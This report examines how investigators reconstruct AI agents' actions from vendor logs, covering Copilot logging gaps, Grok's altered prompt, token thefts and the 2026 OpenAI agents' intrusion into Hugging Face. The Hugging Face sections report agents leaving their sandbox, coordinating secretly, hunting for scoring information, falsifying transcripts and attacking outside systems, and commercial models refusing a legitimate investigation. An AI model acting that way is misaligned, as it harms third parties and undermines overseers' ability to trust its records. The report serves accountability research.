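Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which rated it "important" and said on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to inform customers. It also declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft first explained that customers did not need to act because the fix would reach them automatically, and later that the flaw was not rated "critical".

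That reasoning holds only for customers' future safety, because the fix did not restore the missing entries, and customers who didn't know about the fault had no reason to doubt the old log. A notice giving the affected dates would have let an investigator treat an empty result from that period as "unknown". Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the affected period may be long. Korman could not measure how many entries were missing across Microsoft's customers.

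A second test concerned Copilot Studio, the Microsoft product that organisations use to build their own agents. In August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog created an agent, changed its settings and compared the resulting log with Microsoft's list of events that it should contain. They waited 24 hours in case entries were slow to arrive. As Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) recounts, four kinds of administrative event were missing:

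- changes to the agent's sign-in requirements
- changes to a setting that controls the logging of its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of the agent

An investigator needs these events to work out which configuration an agent was running. If the firm had built its payment agent in Copilot Studio and somebody had published a different version on the morning of the payment, the log would not have recorded the change. The firm might then have assumed that the version it had approved was still running. Somebody with editing rights could also have turned off part of the conversation logging without leaving an entry. Microsoft's separate record of Copilot interactions would not have filled that gap for anonymous users, because it covers only people who have signed in.

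Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced them within two weeks and fixed them by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed on 15 October that all four events now appeared. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that this event was logging as intended and changed its documentation to match.

By 13 November, two of the four events, changes to sign-in requirements and changes to conversation logging, had again stopped appearing. In December Microsoft said that another fix was due on 15 January. On 16 January Datadog found that one of the events appeared only some of the time. Microsoft replied on 2 March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. When Datadog published its account on 10 March, the two events were still unreliable.

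Pistachio and Datadog both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in finding such gaps. But Microsoft reproduced Datadog's original finding, and accepted Korman's report and fixed the fault. Only the later, intermittent gap remains in dispute, and other customers could repeat the test for it on their own accounts.

Both tests worked because the testers knew what they had done and could look for the matching entries. Any customer can do the same by giving an agent harmless tasks and checking the log, but an intermittent fault is easy to miss this way. If a fault drops one entry in ten at random, ten test actions will all appear in the log about 35% of the time, and thirty will all appear about 4% of the time. A real fault may instead depend on the kind of request, in which case a customer could test a hundred requests of other kinds and find nothing.

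Customers can sometimes use other logs to recover part of what is missing. Datadog suggests searching sign-in records and general activity to find out who used Copilot Studio during the gap. This could narrow the list of people to question but would not show what any of them changed.

### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the system prompt of the bot that writes these replies. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change required Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's internal policies. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok then made statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa.

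Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes a since-deleted post by xAI's Igor Babuschkin about an employee who had changed a prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

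People noticed the May change because Grok answers in public and the new replies were strange. A change to a payment agent could be much harder to notice. An added line in the prompt might tell the agent to prefer bank details from a recent email over those on the invoice. Nine invoices without such an email would be paid normally, and if the tenth had one, the wrong payment would look like an ordinary mistake. The vendor's log would show the added line if it recorded the prompt as the model received it, but not if it recorded only the name of the standard prompt.

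The public also has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. Outsiders could read Grok's replies, but xAI held the evidence of who edited the prompt and whether a manager had approved the edit. If a manager had approved it, the edit would count as the vendor's own act rather than an insider's.

According to the US Justice Department, an indictment alleges that Muneeb Akhter, an insider at a different kind of company, deleted about 96 databases of US government information in February 2025. About a minute after deleting one of them, he allegedly asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. Akhter pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. The following month, a jury convicted his brother Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

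Their employer was a government contractor, not an AI vendor, and asking how to clear logs does not prove that anyone cleared them. But the alleged sequence is a reason to keep logs out of reach of the people whose actions they record.

### What does a published prompt prove?

After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code and its revision history. By contrast, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems in July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Meta and DeepSeek had released models that others could run with their own prompts, but did not disclose the prompts used in their own hosted services.

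A file on GitHub is good evidence that a company published a certain text, but much weaker evidence that its servers sent that text to the model. The company could publish one version and run another, forget to update the file, or add instructions just before a request reaches the model. The published text can also be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding that one lab's public prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools, which matter a good deal when the model acts as an agent.

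xAI's own repository failed this test within two months. On 8 July 2025 Grok began to produce antisemitic replies. Two days later, Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, guessed that the cause was a prompt instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. When xAI explained the incident, it blamed different lines, including one that told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison checked the history of the published prompts and found that this text had never been in it.

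The mismatch may not have been deliberate. Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. That would reduce accidental gaps, but xAI would still control the process.

xAI had looked for the lines responsible by removing or changing parts of the prompt and observing how Grok's answers changed. Outsiders could not repeat this test without the prompt that had been running at the time. The programmer Ian Bicking doubted xAI's explanation, pointing out that a small edit to the prompt does not push other models into racism. The published repository did not contain the lines xAI blamed, so it could not settle the disagreement.

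Users sometimes check more directly by asking the model to print its instructions. When a user tried this with Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, the model appeared to refuse, and it answered yes when asked whether its instructions forbade disclosure. Willison later added that the interface might instead have failed to display part of the text, or that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for regular Grok 4. A model's answer about its own prompt needs checking like any other output.

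Publishing a prompt is still useful because it commits the company to a specific text, which anyone who later obtains the real prompt can check. Willison could spot the discrepancy in July only because xAI had published both a history of prompts and an explanation that didn't fit it. But a firm investigating a payment needs to know which text the model received at 10:14 that morning, and it can't learn that from a public file. Similarly, a model name in a log doesn't prove which model ran, although outsiders can test statistically for a swapped model.

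### Stolen credentials at Context.ai and Vercel

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had entered its internal systems. Vercel (2026) reports that the attack began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool that a Vercel employee used.

The tool was a workspace where AI agents built documents and could act in the user's other applications. To let an agent act in another application, the user grants it an access token, which gives it access to the account without the password. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" permissions.

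The intruder broke into Context's cloud environment and apparently took some of these tokens. The intruder used one to get into the employee's Google account at Vercel, then the employee's Vercel account, and then internal systems. The intruder then read some customers' environment variables, settings in which developers often store database passwords and access keys. Customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", so Vercel's systems could turn them back into readable text.

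Context had detected and stopped the intrusion into its cloud environment in March. It hired the forensic company CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut the environment down. But it did not learn until 19 April that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. It learned this from information supplied by Vercel, which was not a customer, and from some further investigation of its own. The AI vendor had investigated its own systems with professional help and missed a theft that became apparent from events at another company.

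Vercel also revised its own description of the incident. It first identified a limited group of affected customers. Its investigators then searched network requests and reads of environment variables for further signs of the intruder, and found a small number of additional compromised accounts. They could do this because Vercel logged each read. The same search found other accounts with signs of compromise that Vercel considers unrelated. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

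Neither company reports that the intruder changed an agent's instructions or edited an agent's log. The documented harm is credential theft, which can still make a record misleading. If a thief took the firm's bank credential from the vendor's vault and used it to send 4,200 euros, the bank would record a payment made with a valid credential, but the agent's session log would contain no payment call. This mismatch would be a strong clue to the theft, but a logging fault like those in Copilot would produce the same mismatch. To tell theft from a logging fault, an investigator would want the vault's record of who fetched the credential, which the vendor also holds.

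Intruders can also change an agent's code. In July 2025 an intruder added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install in their editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token with overly broad permissions let the intruder change the public source code, and the change was automatically included in an official release. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running. TechRepublic's *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* describes the addition as a prompt and notes that the compromised release had been available for almost a week before Amazon acknowledged the problem.

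Because the assistant runs on the programmer's computer, each customer had a copy of the affected version. AWS published that version's hash, so customers could check whether a saved copy was the compromised one. A hosted agent's harness runs only on the vendor's machines. If the vendor replaced a compromised harness on Tuesday, a customer would have no copy to help establish which version had handled Monday's invoices. The intruder could also be an AI agent, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

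### Paying for the log that found the intruder

An intrusion at Microsoft in 2023 is an unusually well-documented example of customers depending on a vendor's logs, although it did not involve AI agents. The main source is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major security incidents. Microsoft cooperated with the Board.

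When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a signed token, and the mail server accepts the token if the signature is valid. A group that Microsoft links to China obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire in March 2021. Because of a separate flaw, the business mail service also accepted tokens signed with this key, so the group could forge a token for essentially any mailbox in the service. The group entered the mail of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

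The mail server treated the intruders as the legitimate owners of these accounts. Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion, which the State Department discovered in June 2023 through an alert written by its own security staff. The alert was triggered by unusual patterns in a log of access to individual mail items, which was available only to customers with a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had such a licence.

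According to the Board, the US cybersecurity agency CISA concluded that the intruders could not have avoided generating these log events. Their activity at other organisations would have generated the same events, but Microsoft had not collected them for customers without the licence. After the discovery, Microsoft switched on the extra logging for known victims, but this recorded only activity from that day on.

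The Commerce Department was one of those victims. Microsoft first told it that the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. The department asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's findings but received only portions of them. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the premium logs. Even the start date of 15 May is uncertain, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days.

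The premium log was not enough on its own. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and the State Department's alert drew on three years of experience. Several victims also told the FBI that they had mistaken Microsoft's eventual notifications for spam.

Microsoft was lucky that its own systems no longer signed tokens with the old key, which made the victims easier to count. Any token signed with that key had to come from the intruders. If they had stolen a key in daily use, Microsoft would have had to separate the forged tokens from many genuine ones.

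The Board's account leaves it still unclear how the key got out. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses but lacked the logs to establish how or when the key was stolen. In September 2023 it published the explanation it called most probable, which was that the key had been saved in a crash dump (a file created when a program fails) and the intruders had then accessed that file. Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct the public account until 12 March 2024. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers were relying on the public account to judge their own risk.

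The Board recommended that cloud companies include security logging in their basic service at no extra charge. It also wanted them to keep records of access to signing keys while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft had begun changing how it charged for detailed logs by the time of the review.

Anthropic similarly reserves Cowork transcripts for its Enterprise plan. A firm on a cheaper plan that has a dispute over a payment may find, as the Commerce Department did, that upgrading afterwards does not recover records the vendor never collected.

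### A vendor that rewrites the log

None of these incidents involved a vendor secretly rewriting a customer's agent log. That remains a threat model of what someone with a certain level of access could do. Dai and colleagues falsified logs, which leaves little doubt that it is technically possible but is not evidence that any vendor has done it to a customer.

Even having no known cases would be hard to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that each secret rewrite had an independent 5% chance of being discovered. Ten rewrites would then all stay hidden about 60% of the time, while a hundred would all stay hidden less than 1% of the time. The absence of known cases would therefore be good evidence against routine forgery, but not against occasional forgery. The chance of discovery may be lower than 5% where the vendor holds the only copy.

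A vendor with something to hide seems more likely to withhold information than to forge a log, which would be riskier. Microsoft chose not to tell customers about the missing Copilot entries, and it left a wrong explanation of the key theft in place for months. Neither decision required falsifying a log entry, and Microsoft could offer a reason for each.

In the firm's case, a vendor could conceal its part in the wrong payment without editing the model's stored output. It could blame a misread invoice and let the transcript expire on schedule, and the firm would have no altered entry to find.

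## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about reconstructing agent behaviour?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had a log of the agents' actions during the attack, and OpenAI had transcripts of what the agents read, wrote and did. For about a week, neither company knew that the other had the rest of the record.

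OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some of the tasks may be impossible, since OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store, which they also used to reach the internet. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

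### What the victim could see

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already recovered more than 17,000 events from logs on a sandbox the agents had used. It had worked out how the intruders got in, which credentials they touched and which of their actions were decoys. It had also concluded that an autonomous agent system carried out the intrusion through many short-lived sandboxes.

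Hugging Face later published a technical report that counted roughly 17,600 actions in total, grouped into 6,280 clusters. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 3,779 of the actions happened on 9 July, the day before the agents found the working credentials. Hugging Face could therefore see some of the preparation as well as the attack. It was partly lucky in this, since most victims have only the logs of their own systems.

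But the company said in its disclosure, "We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents". It could not tell whether the agents used a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Because it did not know the vendor, it could not ask anyone for the rest of the record. The company also could not tell from the action log what task the agents had been given, what they wrote to one another inside OpenAI's network, or why they had chosen Hugging Face.

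Hugging Face also depended on AI vendors when it first tried to analyse the log. The commercial models it asked to read the events refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. The outside investigators later had the same problem at OpenAI, which turned the safeguards off for them.

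### How the two records met

OpenAI had received warnings well before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and the responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded the store. OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

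After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had taken any of OpenAI's data, not realising that its own agents had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July.

OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating a different event, a 19 July alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside service. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's software store.

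These three matches linked the records. Many attackers might find the same leaked password, but an unrelated attacker would be much less likely to also use the same storage account and leave traces of OpenAI's internal store. Neither company could see this connection until they compared findings. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI itself, the two investigations might have stayed separate for much longer.

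The agents' written reasoning contained warning signs, but nobody was reading it at the time. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines this reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Both companies kept revising what they told the public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its post to say that the agents had broken into four accounts at four services. OpenAI did not name the services but promised to notify them. Hugging Face edited its post to clarify that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked. One of Modal's customers had left an entry point open, and the agents had used it as a base.

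### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine its records, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their scope was 26 June to 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.

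The reconstruction relied on two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which customers cannot normally see. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators started with only some of this material. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could find which agent wrote the message for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the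 relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected any ExploitGym run from that week that had accessed the message board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact actions that wrote them. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Each message on the board should match an action in some transcript, so a message without a match reveals a gap in the transcripts. A single log cannot provide this completeness check. Gaps can occur even when the vendor isn't hiding anything. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was a sensible way to find the break-in, but it missed most of the activity around it. The investigators learned only on their third visit, when they had the larger set, that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts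 examined.

One weakness of this check is that OpenAI supplied both records. It also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the board much, but they cannot rule it out. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 7 July, and OpenAI told them that the messages on the earlier board had been erased when it replaced the store. OpenAI's report says that it preserved the old store's files, so some of that material may still exist.

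The investigators had the transcripts but found them hard to read. Many were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments in which models process text. The transcripts had start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of usage that OpenAI provided free. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them but are not confident that they would have noticed.

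### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Wijk and colleagues, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Unknown | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | The same two, at about 95% and 5% of the agents |
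| When did it begin? | Earlier that week or the weekend before | First message-board post on 12 May; internet access on 8 July | Main message board set up on 8 July |
| What were the agents after? | Not known | Solutions to their test tasks | Mainly information about how the test was scored |
| How far did they get? | Some internal datasets and several credentials | 41 workers, four private repositories, administrator access to one cluster | Outside the agreed scope |

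The disagreement about motive matters most for reconstruction because both sides had the agents' reasoning. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. About 60 seemed mainly interested in the scoring program and about 30 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. If motive is this uncertain even with full access to the agents' reasoning, an investigator who had only their actions could do little more than guess at it.

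The reports are also hard to reconcile on falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, though all the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log, but the investigators guessed that a grader would have used the same kind of transcript they had. An outsider can't settle this without access to both logs.

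### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI set the dates, agreed the seven questions in advance and could remove any non-public information from the report. The agreement excluded questions about OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes. The investigators could quote no more than thirty snippets of the agents' reasoning. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI had blocked even its own researchers from using that model.

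Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI could decline to invite the same investigators next time, so they had a reason to avoid offending it, while OpenAI got credit for letting outsiders in. Some critics wanted investigators with legal powers and editorial control, like those who examine air crashes in the United States.

The investigators concede part of this. They write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They took no payment beyond the free usage, and they stand by their conclusions. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and providing more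 data when asked, and consider the exercise a strong precedent.

The terms of the investigators' access were better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an open-weight model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 the investigators could describe the terms of their access and say whether important material had been removed. An inquiry designed only to flatter OpenAI also probably would not have reported that the company's first set of transcripts was mostly incomplete. The critics have a stronger case about the questions the investigators were not allowed to ask. The report contains almost nothing about whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents in June, though it has a good deal about what they did between 7 and 13 July.

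METR had already proposed something more ambitious. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, METR wants companies to keep a systematic record of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst. These researchers would be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
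- read complete transcripts, or work in the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, its staff eventually got the transcripts, and they interviewed nine researchers. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model, and their work did not cover why training had produced this behaviour.

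### Finding the right session

The Hugging Face case was unusual in its scale, but the underlying problem is common. Someone harmed by an agent can see what it did but not whose it was. The vendor knows which account ran each session but may not know that one of them caused harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls linking the harm to the account *agent attribution*, and proposes planting a marker that the vendor can later find in its logs.

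Suppose an agent is sending a company's support desk hundreds of abusive messages. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, replies with a message containing an invented case number. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the number ends up in the vendor's log. The authorised body then sends the likely vendors the number and the time the agent read the message. Each vendor searches only the sessions active around that time. A vendor that finds the number can warn or suspend the account, or release the details through legal process.

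An exact string works as a marker only if it reaches the model unchanged. Software that summarises a web page or transcribes a phone call may lose it, and someone who expects a marker can have every message paraphrased first. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use features of the content that survive rewording, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. Each feature is ordinary in context, so the marker does not stand out, and the combination identifies the session. The authorised body draws *k* features at random from a list of *n* and keeps its choice secret from the agent's user. The vendor reports a match if a session contains at least *m* of those *k* features.

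Requiring several features together reduces false matches. Suppose each feature appears by chance in 10% of ordinary sessions, independently of the others. With nine features and a threshold of six, about six in 100,000 unrelated sessions would match, so a search of 10,000 would produce less than one false match on average. Matches are also hard to avoid. With 30 features and the same threshold, a user who wanted to be certain of avoiding a match would have to remove 25 of the features from everything the agent reads, including information it needs. Crosley's *AI Agent Ownership Is the Trust Primitive* cites a test from the paper's first version in which filtering out possible markers cut a hacking agent's success rate from 51% to 9%.

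The method depends on the vendor to keep the relevant logs, search them faithfully and report what it finds. Chocron and colleagues assume that it does, and leave dishonest or compromised vendors out of scope. The method also doesn't cover agents whose models run on their users' own machines. A match shows that a session read the marked content, but doesn't prove that the session caused the harm.

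Hugging Face could have tried this only while the agents were still active, by leaving a marked file where they would find it. Even then, a vendor that searched only its customers' sessions would have missed an internal test. After the attack, any sufficiently rare long string that the agents had read could have served as an accidental marker, as the stolen credentials in effect did when they connected the two investigations on 20 July.

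The small firm with the wrong 4,200 euro payment, by contrast, already knows which vendor and account to ask about. The invoice number could help the vendor find the exact model call, but it would not show whether anyone had altered the stored output.

### An internal test and a customer's agent

OpenAI stresses that the agents in this incident ran under different conditions from its customers' agents. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do, and the agents lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that its products use. In OpenAI's later tests, its product instructions and harness could reduce the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent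 would behave this way.

The incident is better evidence about records, although here too the conditions differed from those of a customer's dispute, and mostly made reconstruction easier. OpenAI was both the vendor and the user, so it could read the transcripts without intruding on a customer's privacy. It had the raw reasoning, could question the staff who had set up the test, and was under intense public pressure to explain itself. A customer disputing one payment has a far smaller record to search but little of this access.

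The investigators also benefited from how long the transcripts were kept. Their third visit, which produced the nearly complete set, began on 15 August, 33 days after the last events in scope. If the 30-day limit on OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for developers had applied to these transcripts, and nobody had ordered their preservation, all of them would have been deleted by then.

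## How do courts, police and regulators reach an agent's records?

In a lawsuit, a judge can order the vendor to keep logs it would otherwise delete, and later to give them to the other side. Police can get a warrant for the logs, and regulators can issue their own demands. Any of these can go directly to the vendor, so the user may learn of them late or never.

The small firm might want a court to preserve the session log of its 4,200 euro payment. But the unpaid supplier might also sue the firm and ask for everything the firm's staff typed into the agent.

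### The instruments in US law

| Instrument | Who issues it | What they must show | Does the user hear of it? | Can the user object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police preservation request | Investigators, without a judge | Nothing to a court | The law requires no notice | Hardly, without knowing of it |
| Preservation order in a lawsuit | Judge | That relevant evidence may be lost, weighed against the burden of keeping it | The parties do; others may read of it in the news | Parties can; outsiders need the court's permission to take part |
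| Discovery request or civil subpoena | A party's lawyer | Relevance and proportionality, if someone objects | The parties do; outsiders often do not | Yes, if they know of it |
| Search warrant | Judge, at the request of police or prosecutors | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | The law does not require notice when the warrant goes to the vendor | Usually only later, in a criminal case |
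| Regulator's demand | The agency | A lawful investigation and relevant material | Usually not | The company can; its users rarely get the chance |
| Nondisclosure order | Judge | Reason to believe that notice would cause harm, such as flight or destroyed evidence | The order forbids the vendor to tell them | The vendor can; the user does not know of it |

A police preservation request obliges the vendor to keep a copy of existing records for 90 days, and investigators can extend this once for another 90. They still need a warrant or other legal process to see the copy. The request matters when the vendor deletes prompts after 30 days, because a warrant can take longer than that to prepare.

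A company must also preserve evidence, even without an order, once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps and the evidence is permanently lost, a federal court can impose remedies under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The harshest remedies, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

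If the firm plans to sue its vendor, it should promptly write to the vendor and identify the session, so that the vendor cannot later say it had no reason to expect a claim. If the dispute is only with the supplier, the vendor is a third party and generally has no duty to keep anything until it receives a subpoena.

### An email law from 1986

The main US statute on records held by online services is the Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed in 1986 with email and rented computing in mind. It bars companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications unless an exception applies. Exceptions cover consent, warrants and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. The Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so a litigant who wants an opponent's email normally has to get it from the opponent.

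Police face a lower legal standard for getting information about an account than for getting its contents. They can get the customer's name, address, payment details and login times with a subpoena. For more detailed records, they must convince a judge, with "specific and articulable facts", that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The Act's text still allows police to get some older contents without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and large providers generally insist on one.

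How much of this applies to a chatbot or an agent is unsettled. When a company stores or processes customers' data, the Act protects the contents only if the company is not authorised to look at them for other purposes. A vendor whose terms allow it to train models on chats arguably fails that condition. A mail company could not release an email in response to a civil subpoena, but it might be less clear whether an agent's vendor could release the copy that the agent had read into its session log.

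### The order to keep deleted chats

The best-documented dispute over a vendor's logs began as a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to train models. Other publishers brought similar cases. The group, known in court as the news plaintiffs, wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles.

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve the logs. Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even where a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy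 law might require it.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and developers who used OpenAI's API without a zero data retention agreement, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and Wang refused in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025) three days after the first. On 3 June OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified its breadth. Stein rejected the appeal on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This suggests that deleted chats differ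 from the remaining ones, so the remaining chats alone could be misleading.

The users themselves had little say. One of them asked to intervene in June 2025 to protect their own chats, and Wang refused.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed and filed on 9 October, required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

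Later that month OpenAI said it still held limited data from April to September 2025. The data presumably starts in April because of the 30-day deletion period, since chats deleted in mid-April would still have been on OpenAI's systems when Wang signed the order.

If the firm had built its payment agent on OpenAI's API and made the payment in June 2025, the order would have kept logs that OpenAI would normally have deleted in July. But OpenAI stored the data separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and promised to use it only to meet legal obligations, so the firm would probably have needed its own court order to get the logs.

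### Twenty million conversations

The publishers had to seek access to the preserved logs separately. OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, and the two sides settled on 20 million, which OpenAI drew at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it offered to search the sample for text from the Times' articles and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the Times refused.

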